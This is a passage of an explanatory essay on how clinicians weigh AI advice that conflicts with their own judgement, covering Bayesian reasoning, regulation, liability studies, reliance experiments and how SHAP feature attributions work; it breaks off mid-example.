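An odd explanation should lower confidence in the advice only if odd explanations are commoner when the advice is wrong than when it is right. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients, and doctors find its explanation odd in 20% of the cases it gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong. (All the numbers in this example and the next are made up.) For 1,000 patients, the result is:

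| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks odd | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| Explanation looks sensible | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| All patients | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A doctor who sees an odd explanation should therefore be 75% confident in the advice instead of 90%. The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds that the advice is right = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.6) = 9 × 1/3 = 3, or 3 to 1

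How far an odd explanation should lower confidence depends only on how many times more common odd explanations are with wrong advice than with right advice. If doctors found 20% of explanations odd whether the advice was right or wrong, confidence in this model's advice would stay at 90%, however baffling the explanation. For confidence to fall to 50%, odd explanations would have to be nine times as common with wrong advice as with right advice.

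The ratio depends on why the reasoning looks odd. The reversed chest-pain labels in the heart disease data made explanations misleading whether or not the prediction was right, so a doctor who noticed the problem would have learned nothing about the patient. A shortcut is harder to judge, because a model that uses one may still give many right answers at the hospital that supplied its training data. At another hospital, the doctor would be wrong to start from 90%. As the asthma case showed, an answer counts as right only if it is right for the decision the doctor is making.

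Poor written reasoning from a leading language model is probably a reason to doubt its diagnosis, since experts' scores for the reasoning and for the diagnosis were closely correlated. Fluent writing is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct, because explanations can be fluent whether the answer is right or wrong.

A developer could measure both rates by showing clinicians explanations from cases with known answers, without revealing the answers, and asking which explanations look odd. Without those rates a doctor has to guess, and the medical reasons some papers gave for the reversed chest-pain result suggest that people guess badly.

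An odd explanation can also change a doctor's opinion of the whole system. One strange chart should hardly affect that opinion if the 90% figure comes from a thousand recent patients at the doctor's own hospital. But if the figure comes from a sales brochure, a run of strange charts is a good reason to ask for a local test.

### Why it can help that a model reasons differently

Suppose a doctor and a model each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the model 85%. Their errors are independent, so the model is as likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong as when the doctor is right.

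| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 68% | 12% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 17% | 3% |

With only two possible answers, the clinician and the model agree in 71% of cases, either because both are right or because both are wrong. When they agree, they are right about 96% of the time (68 of 71). In the other 29%, where they disagree, the model is right about 59% of the time (17 of 29).

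The doctor gains so much from agreement because the two make different mistakes, so a model that reasons like the doctor is a poor second opinion. Suppose the model had learned to reason that way and tended to fail on the same patients, so that both were wrong in 12% of cases instead of 3%. Each would be right as often as before, but when they agreed, they would be right only 87% of the time. They would disagree less often, and the model would be right in 73% of those disagreements. However, even a referee who always picked the right side would be right in only 88% of all cases, compared with 97% when the errors are independent.

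A doctor and a model that reason differently can still make the same errors. Both may be looking at the same blurred film. Developers also often train image models on labels from doctors, so a model can copy doctors' mistakes even when it uses features that no doctor would. The only way to find out how much their errors overlap is to count how often both are wrong about the same patients.

The 59% is also an average, and it can hide large differences between patients. Suppose the model is right about 95% of ordinary patients, who make up three quarters of the total, and 55% of unusual ones, for an average of 85%. If the doctor is right 80% of the time in both groups, the model is right in 83% of the disagreements about ordinary patients but only 23% of those about unusual ones. The doctor's accuracy varies too. A doctor who is justifiably 95% sure should expect the model to be right in only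 23% of disagreements, even if it is right about 85% of patients like this one. Neither calculation is useful if the published accuracy does not hold at the doctor's hospital.

The model's 59% chance of being right in a disagreement is close to even, so a little extra evidence can change which answer the doctor should follow. If odd explanations are three times as common with wrong advice as with correct advice, an odd one cuts that chance to 32%, and the doctor should keep the original answer. But a doctor who has already reached a different conclusion may find almost any argument for the model's answer odd. Suppose the explanation strikes the doctor as odd in 80% of the disagreements where the model is right and 90% of those where it is wrong. An odd explanation then lowers the model's chance only from 59% to 56%, and the doctor should still follow its advice. Doctors are therefore most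 likely to find an explanation odd when they already disagree with the advice, which is also when its oddness is the weakest evidence that the advice is wrong.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "simply a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, for example when they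 consider how a patient differs from the people in a trial.

London wants developers to test each system for a specific decision, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and discourage other uses. He does not ask doctors to trust a model just because it looks accurate. In the asthma case, he thinks the mistake would be using the model for a decision nobody had validated it for.

This is right about the model, but it understates how much the readable rule helped. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the same treatment had shaped those records too. Only a forward-looking trial could have exposed it, and that might have put patients at risk. The doctors spotted the danger just by reading the one-line rule.

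The comparison with drugs is also limited because a lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital, whereas a model can become less accurate when the scanners or patients change. London's demand for repeated audits partly addresses this problem. Where nobody has run the trials he asks for, his argument gives a doctor no reason to set doubts aside. Nobody has run such trials on the sepsis dosing advice, so the physician who went against it was not prejudiced against proven accuracy.

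In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this is a sufficient reason for designers to build them, since an accurate system that clinicians ignore does patients no good. They also argue that clinicians may be justified in this preference, because the benefit to patients depends on how people interpret the output. The claim about benefit can be tested. It holds only if interpretability improves decisions more than the loss of accuracy worsens them.

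Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) use the theory of knowledge to defend opaque systems. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a result because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process, a view they call computational reliabilism. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the model, for example validation and the model's record of past successes and failures, and most people trust a thermometer on the same basis.

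A long-standing problem for reliabilism is that any result belongs to many classes at once. The model in the example above is 85% reliable across all patients but 55% reliable for unusual ones. A doctor with an unusual patient needs the second figure, but reliabilism provides no rule for choosing the class, and often nobody has measured the model's reliability for the narrower one. An explanation may help here even if it doesn't reveal the mechanism. A chart that gives great weight to a blood test distorted by the patient's kidney failure could alert the doctor that this patient belongs to a class in which the model does badly.

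Later work has turned to what justifies the doctor's trust itself. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) applies reliabilism to the belief that a system, such as one that predicts sepsis, is trustworthy. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel agreed that only warranted trust should be promoted, and that a full assessment has to include practical considerations as well as questions of knowledge. Durán and Jongsma had similarly conceded that a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on it, because the doctor still has to work out what would be good for the patient.

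### When the doctor and the algorithm disagree

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) compare a doctor's disagreement with an algorithm to a disagreement between two doctors. They argue that machine learning may make diagnosis more accurate but also make it harder to judge whether a particular diagnosis is reliable. They think this uncertainty can undermine the clinician's authority as an expert.

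*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, contrasts disagreements between doctors with disagreements between a doctor and an algorithm. Two equally experienced doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and perhaps find an error or a blind spot. It is unclear how much weight an algorithm's opinion deserves, and according to some of the literature, an algorithm can never justify its reasoning adequately or be an equal "sparring partner". Most authors in the review nevertheless thought that doctors would keep their authority and responsibility. One suggestion was to train doctors to handle such disagreements.

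A hospital can determine how much weight to give the system's advice by counting how often the system turns out to be right when it and the doctors disagree. That figure will not help a doctor find the mistake in a particular case, as a conversation with a colleague can. A doctor can now question a language model about its advice, but the model's answer is useful for finding an error only if it accurately describes how the model reached that advice.

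Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel (2022) consider conflicts between doctors and AI in which neither has made an identifiable error. They worry that the burden of proof will shift, so that doctors must prove the machine wrong to depart from its advice but need not explain following it. They draw on the idea of "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems to set out conditions for meaningful disagreement that would preserve the doctor's moral responsibility. When the model is right in 59% of disagreements, a rule that doctors must defer unless they can prove an error would impose the wrong answer in up to 41% of them, which supports part of their concern.

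Doctors seem to want another person involved when a doctor and an AI disagree, based on the answers of about 160 doctors in the 2024 survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*.

| | AI and doctors equally accurate | AI more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Request a third opinion | 53% | 68% |
| Favour the doctor | 44% | 18% |
| Favour the AI | 1% | 11% |

If there is time, it is sensible to ask a second doctor. In the yes-or-no example, if the second doctor is also right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the first doctor and the model, they would settle 80% of the disagreements correctly. Always following the model would settle 59% correctly. Two doctors with the same training probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

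Always preferring human judgement is harder to defend. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. The students were not told which was more accurate, so they were not necessarily wrong. But in the example, always siding with the doctor over the model would give the wrong answer in most disagreements.

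Clinicians who already use AI tools disagree about how much authority to give them. In interviews about melanoma detection, *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025) found that some regarded an AI second opinion as coming from a more expert colleague, and others as coming from a peer or someone less expert.

### Giving reasons to other people

A doctor may have good grounds for following an AI system but little to tell the patient beyond "It is usually right about people like you." That is a reason, and doctors often say much the same about a drug, but some patients also want someone to take responsibility for the judgement. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, a 2024 interview study, one participant described a system's advice about implanting a defibrillator as just more data, like a reading from a heart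 monitor, rather than a second opinion. Several said they would be more understanding of a mistake by a human doctor than of one by an AI.

American law asks for reviewable reasons at one particular point. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

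1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

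Software that fails a criterion remains a device under FDA oversight, so opaque systems can still legally reach hospitals by that route. The image classifiers discussed earlier all fail the first criterion, regardless of how their outputs are explained.

The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not binding, but it shows what the FDA means by a basis. The professional should learn which inputs the software uses and why they are relevant, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and whether the patients in the data resemble the professional's own. The software should also flag each patient's missing or unexpected values. Much of this is the evidence of reliability called for by London and by Durán and Jongsma, and a developer could supply it without making the model transparent.

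The FDA also wants some account of the individual recommendation. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program fails the fourth criterion because the professional cannot tell what information from the record it considers, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the suggestion. A feature attribution might identify those variables, but, as with the sepsis chart, it can leave out how they lead to the recommendation.

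The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, the FDA still oversees it. This comes close to a rule that programs with unfamiliar reasoning get more scrutiny, however accurate they are. Such caution makes sense for a regulator, which cannot assume that every developer has properly tested a surprising association.

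The FDA also rules out urgent decisions, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice and is then more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis therefore remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

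The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the makers of high-risk systems. Article 13 requires them to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation or specifies when a doctor should override the output.

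Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most medical AI counts as high-risk because European device law already requires an independent body to assess it. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the resulting duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market by the 2028 deadline can stay there without meeting the requirements unless their design changes significantly.

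The duties may also shrink before they apply. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would keep AI medical devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later reinstated some of them.

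### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides AI

Neither set of rules settles who pays when a patient is harmed, and doctors worry about this. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study on psychiatry, one doctor asked, "How do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unorthodox AI advice would be especially exposed to liability, because malpractice law favours standard care.

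Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

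Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. German courts usually appoint a medical expert whose opinion carries great weight, so the researchers recruited 248 physicians as well as laypeople. The average ratings were:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
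|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose was judged least favorably. More surprisingly, a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose got little or no credit for it (last two rows), and in the 2020 survey was judged slightly less favorably than one who accepted the advice.

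The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell among Americans from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues regard their results as a replication, and the pattern is similar, but a penalty that fell by more than half in three years is a poor basis for advising doctors in 2026. The scenarios also varied only the recommendation and the doctor's response to it, so they don't show how a jury would treat a doctor who wrote in the notes that the system's explanation made no medical sense and explained why.

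Radiologists face a similar problem when they miss something that AI has flagged. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which laypeople judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, just over 56% sided with the patient suing the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half did. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the bleed.

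Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 follow-up by the same group, which used the same hypothetical case to study how the radiologist worked with the AI. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. AJMC (2026) notes that the study could not predict the outcomes of real cases.

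AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants in the first experiment were less harsh toward a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew how often the AI was wrong. The radiologist also needs that error rate when reading the scan, because an alarm is weaker evidence of a bleed if the system raises many false ones.

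## What do clinicians do when AI advice conflicts with their own judgement?

Fear of a lawsuit may push doctors to follow advice they doubt. In experiments, which carry no such risk, the results vary widely. Some clinicians barely change their first opinion, while others accept half of the wrong recommendations they see.

### Four responses to sepsis advice

In the sepsis study, each of the 24 intensive care clinicians treated one patient without AI advice and three with it. For both fluid and vasopressor, they could start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. Sivaraman and colleagues picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients. The researchers identified four patterns from what the clinicians said as they decided.

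| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision as if the advice were not there |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Took the whole recommendation or none of it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The seven who ignored the advice were usually confident before they looked at it. One had already decided to give fluid because the patient was young, had no heart problems and had lost a lot of fluid. In three of the group's 21 decisions with AI, the clinician never mentioned the recommendation. Some kept their decision but became less sure of it. One physician said the advice had made them think about vasopressors more than usual, but still gave fluid.

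The three who considered the advice followed it when they were unsure. One of them was ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and deferred to the AI, but dismissed its vasopressor dose for another patient outright. The two who relied on the advice were attending physicians, the most senior doctors on the unit. Clinicians who relied on it often stressed that the system was based on objective data.

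Negotiation was the most common pattern. A sepsis recommendation covers which treatments to give, how much, and when, and a clinician can accept some of these parts without the others. In 14 of the group's 36 decisions, clinicians agreed with the advice on fluid or on vasopressors but not on both. One decided to start a vasopressor as the AI suggested, noticed that the patient had not yet had any fluid, and added some. Another thought the suggested vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours to see whether it worked.

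Clinicians discussed the AI's recommended dose in 12 decisions and usually rejected it. The AI often recommended far less fluid than clinicians normally give, because its dose levels came from old records in which most four-hour blocks contained little fluid. One level was 75 ml over four hours, which a physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". When the dose looked plausible, though, one physician was glad to have one fewer decision to make.

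Clinicians in this group were more willing to follow the AI's advice over their own judgement when the patient seemed stable. One who preferred fluid accepted the AI's recommendation of a vasopressor because "it's a coin toss anyway". But the advice had no influence on half of the group's decisions.

Counting how often clinicians agreed with the AI misses most of this. The physician who gave fluid and postponed the vasopressor would be counted as rejecting the recommendation. By a strict count, clinicians chose the same action as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. The study was small, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

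Even the 42% figure overstates how often clinicians gave way to the AI. For two of the four patients, the AI's advice pointed in the same direction as the choice most attending physicians made without it. Roughly 30 of the 72 decisions made with AI matched its advice, but only six of those went against the attending physicians' majority. The AI's advice conflicted with the majority view for the other two patients, who account for about half of the 72 decisions, and clinicians fully followed it in about one in six of those decisions.

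Eleven clinicians mentioned collecting more information at the bedside, which the study did not offer as a response. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluid, they would raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart, and use ultrasound to see whether the circulation improved. This is a good way to settle a disagreement because it produces evidence that neither the doctor nor the AI had.

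### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Nobody knows the right dose for these sepsis patients, so it is unclear whether the clinicians who ignored the advice were right to do so. Küper and colleagues could judge their participants' decisions because they knew the diagnosis for every image. Each of their 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), then saw the AI's rating, without an explanation, next to their own and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it misclassify five of the 24 lesions.

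| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The first row shows severe under-reliance. When dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only about one time in ten. Their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas always copying the AI would have given 79%. When only one of the two was right, it was the AI 71% of the time, but the dermatologists adopted its answer in only 11% of these disagreements.

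A doctor who never changed an answer would score 100% in the second row, so the 86% there is not by itself evidence of good judgement. The dermatologists abandoned 14% of their right answers when the advice was wrong and only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right, so these figures give no sign that they could tell good advice from bad. The weight of advice, which also captures small shifts towards the advice, was slightly higher when the advice was correct.

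The scoring may explain part of the discrepancy. Küper and colleagues counted middle ratings, from 41 to 60, as wrong whatever the diagnosis. On a benign lesion, a dermatologist who moved from 35 to 45 therefore went from right to wrong, while one who moved from 90 to 50 was still marked wrong.

Some of this caution would be sensible in a clinic, where dermatologists who disagree with the AI can re-examine the patient or take a biopsy. In the experiment, they had only the images and the advice but still gave the advice very little weight.

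### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), published in July 2026, reports two experiments in which physicians relied too much on AI. The 105 physicians in the first experiment and 118 in the second treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

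The labels did not affect recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The researchers took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct answer.

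| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| **Experiment 1:** rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2:** share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| **Experiment 2:** rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Acting on the labels limited the evidence the physicians could gather that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, they left on average only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. But limited evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. Recovery was just as common without the drug, yet the physicians rated its effectiveness at 47.

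It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, because neither of the new experiments included a group that saw no labels. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and laypeople made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task that did not attribute the labels to AI.

Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications. This argument justifies the physicians' first few decisions better than it justifies the ratings they gave after seeing 60 patients.

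The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) used more familiar medicine. It recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the advice. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the advice had been right and won or lost ten points.

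The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted that group's 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of correct ones.

Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. On average, they had some sense of the quality of the advice, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. We can't tell from this average whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation had doubted it.

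Training does not seem to stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, reports that all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Physicians with accurate advice for all six cases averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done even worse without the course.

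### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast between the dermatologists and the nurses comes from how the researchers counted. Küper and colleagues recorded a first answer, so they could leave out doctors who had already made the AI's mistake. Choudhury and colleagues had no first answers, so their 50% includes any participants who would have been wrong anyway.

The dermatologists look much less independent if we count their results in a similar way. When the AI was wrong, their final answer was also wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%), and in 543 of those cases they had been wrong before they saw the advice. The 56% includes undecided ratings from the middle of the scale, so it somewhat overstates their agreement with the AI. But it is fairer to compare the nurses' 50% with this figure than with the 14% of right answers that the dermatologists gave up.

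*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often physicians make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. Physicians saw the AI's suggestions in some consultations, and in others the system ran in the background, hidden from them. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, most of the shared mistakes would have happened without physicians seeing the advice.

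Clinicians may still adopt the AI's answer after recording their own. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own (79%), and 379 of those 395 final diagnoses were right. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's right answer, so over-reliance on the AI cannot explain those 33 changes.

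The quality of the advice does not seem to explain the gap between the ear doctors' 79% and the dermatologists' 11%. The AI was right in at least 76% of the disagreements about ears, compared with 71% of those about skin. The response format may have contributed, since a dermatologist had to move a slider across an undecided middle zone before a change of mind counted, while an ear doctor only had to choose another diagnosis. The dermatologists also knew that the AI would be wrong about one lesion in five. No study has tested these differences separately.

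Expertise has a modest effect on how much clinicians rely on AI advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, and professors of ear medicine accepted its answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. Professors were not especially good at choosing when to reject the advice, as their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did so. Junior residents did far worse, with 8 of 48. In the sepsis study, seniority was not obviously connected to the four patterns.

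The strength of the first opinion probably matters more, at least in intensive care, where clinicians tended to dismiss the advice when they felt sure and use it when they did not. Küper and colleagues instead tested whether dermatologists' confidence changed the link between trust and reliance, and found that it did not. They judged confidence by how close a dermatologist's first rating was to either end of the scale. Their result does not show whether confident dermatologists changed their ratings less overall.

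In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians knew nothing about the disease and saw the AI's label before making their first decision, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. The label conflicted with evidence that came later, and they read that evidence with the label in mind.

A difficult case can make a clinician more willing to take advice but less able to judge it. In the nurse-dominant pilot, however, participants trusted the AI less when they found a case hard, and the gap in their trust between right and wrong recommendations was smaller. Choudhury and colleagues treat the second finding as a hypothesis for later studies because it comes from an exploratory analysis of only 68 people. The gap was wider among participants with more than ten years' experience.

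Participants often over-relied on the AI in both studies that gave feedback after every case. In the pilot, 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation. The acceptance rate across the ten later wrong recommendations was 51%, after participants had learned that the AI made mistakes. The cases differed, so this does not show that feedback increased over-reliance.

This kind of feedback helps people spot the next wrong recommendation only if the errors follow a pattern. The physicians in the drug experiments had an even harder task, because they had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients in their heads.

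Doctors who hold back from following AI advice probably don't do so out of a general dislike of machines. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty judged specialist advice that they believed came from either a human or an AI. They rated the advice about as highly in both cases and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates. This doesn't show that they relied on the advice appropriately, since doctors could be equally uncritical or equally dismissive of both sources.

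In an earlier experiment, described in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine saw chest X-rays with correct or incorrect advice, labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist. According to Choudhury and colleagues, wrong advice made the doctors less accurate, and sizeable groups of both the radiologists and the less specialized doctors repeatedly followed it.

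### Objections to the decision and objections to the reasons

Most of these experiments cannot show whether clinicians objected to the AI's recommendation or to the reasoning behind it. The dermatologists saw the AI's advice only as a point on a scale, and the physicians in the drug experiments saw it only as a label, so neither group had any reasoning to disagree with. Choudhury and colleagues asked how transparent each recommendation seemed, but they averaged the answer with ratings of trust and willingness to act.

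The sepsis study comes closest to separating disagreement with the AI's recommendation from disagreement with its reasoning, because the clinicians explained their thinking aloud. The physicians who were puzzled by the AI's use of blood urea nitrogen doubted its reasoning. Others objected to the recommendation itself. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guideline of giving fluid before vasopressors, and one who saw no reason to raise a patient's blood pressure said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI".

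But Sivaraman and colleagues did not vary the reasons given to different clinicians for the same recommendation, so nobody can tell how many would have accepted the advice if the chart had made sense to them. Researchers could find out by recording each clinician's own decision, then showing them the same correct recommendation with either familiar or strange reasons.

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 clinicians, from physicians to social workers, about HIV care. The clinicians saw a mock-up of a system that predicts viral failure, when treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. Many looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, because they use these to judge risk themselves. They also wanted the system to consider homelessness, money and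 family support. A list of reasons that left out these factors would probably look wrong to them, even if the prediction was accurate.

Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians wanted more explanation when a prediction differed from their own. As direct evidence, they quote one participant, who would ask why the AI rated a patient high risk if they thought the risk was moderate or low, but would probably not look at the explanation if they agreed with the rating. Other participants wanted reasons so that they could act on them. One said that if homelessness accounted for part of a patient's risk, a social worker might be able to help find housing.

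If many clinicians open an explanation only after a disagreement, they will miss the cases in which the AI agrees with them because of a shortcut, such as relying on the metal token on an X-ray.

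## Do lists of influential factors change what clinicians decide?

Explanations of AI predictions based on patient records are usually feature attributions, which list the factors that most influenced the prediction. *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data* (Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar) reports that SHAP was the most widely used method for such data between 2017 and 2023. Developers hope that clinicians will follow the advice when the factors make medical sense and reject it when they do not. In experiments so far, these lists have made little difference to decisions, although they have sometimes raised trust.

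### How a feature attribution works

Suppose a model predicts a sepsis patient's risk of death from three inputs: age, blood pressure and lactate, which rises in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. (All the numbers here are made up.) The model's average prediction is 10%, but it predicts 28% for one patient who is young but has low blood pressure and high lactate. SHAP divides the 18-percentage-point difference among the three inputs.

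It starts from the average prediction and adds this patient's values one at a time. Until it adds a value, it substitutes values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

| Values taken from this patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 6% |
| Blood pressure | 16% |
| Lactate | 20% |
| Age and blood pressure | 12% |
| Age and lactate | 14% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 34% |
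| All three | 28% |

The effect of an input depends on which values are already in place. Low blood pressure adds 6 points if it comes first (10% to 16%) but 14 points if it comes after lactate (20% to 34%). SHAP therefore works through all six possible orders and averages the results. Blood pressure adds 6 points in three of the orders and 14 in the other three, so its score is 10. The same procedure gives lactate 13 and age −5, and the scores add up to the prediction:

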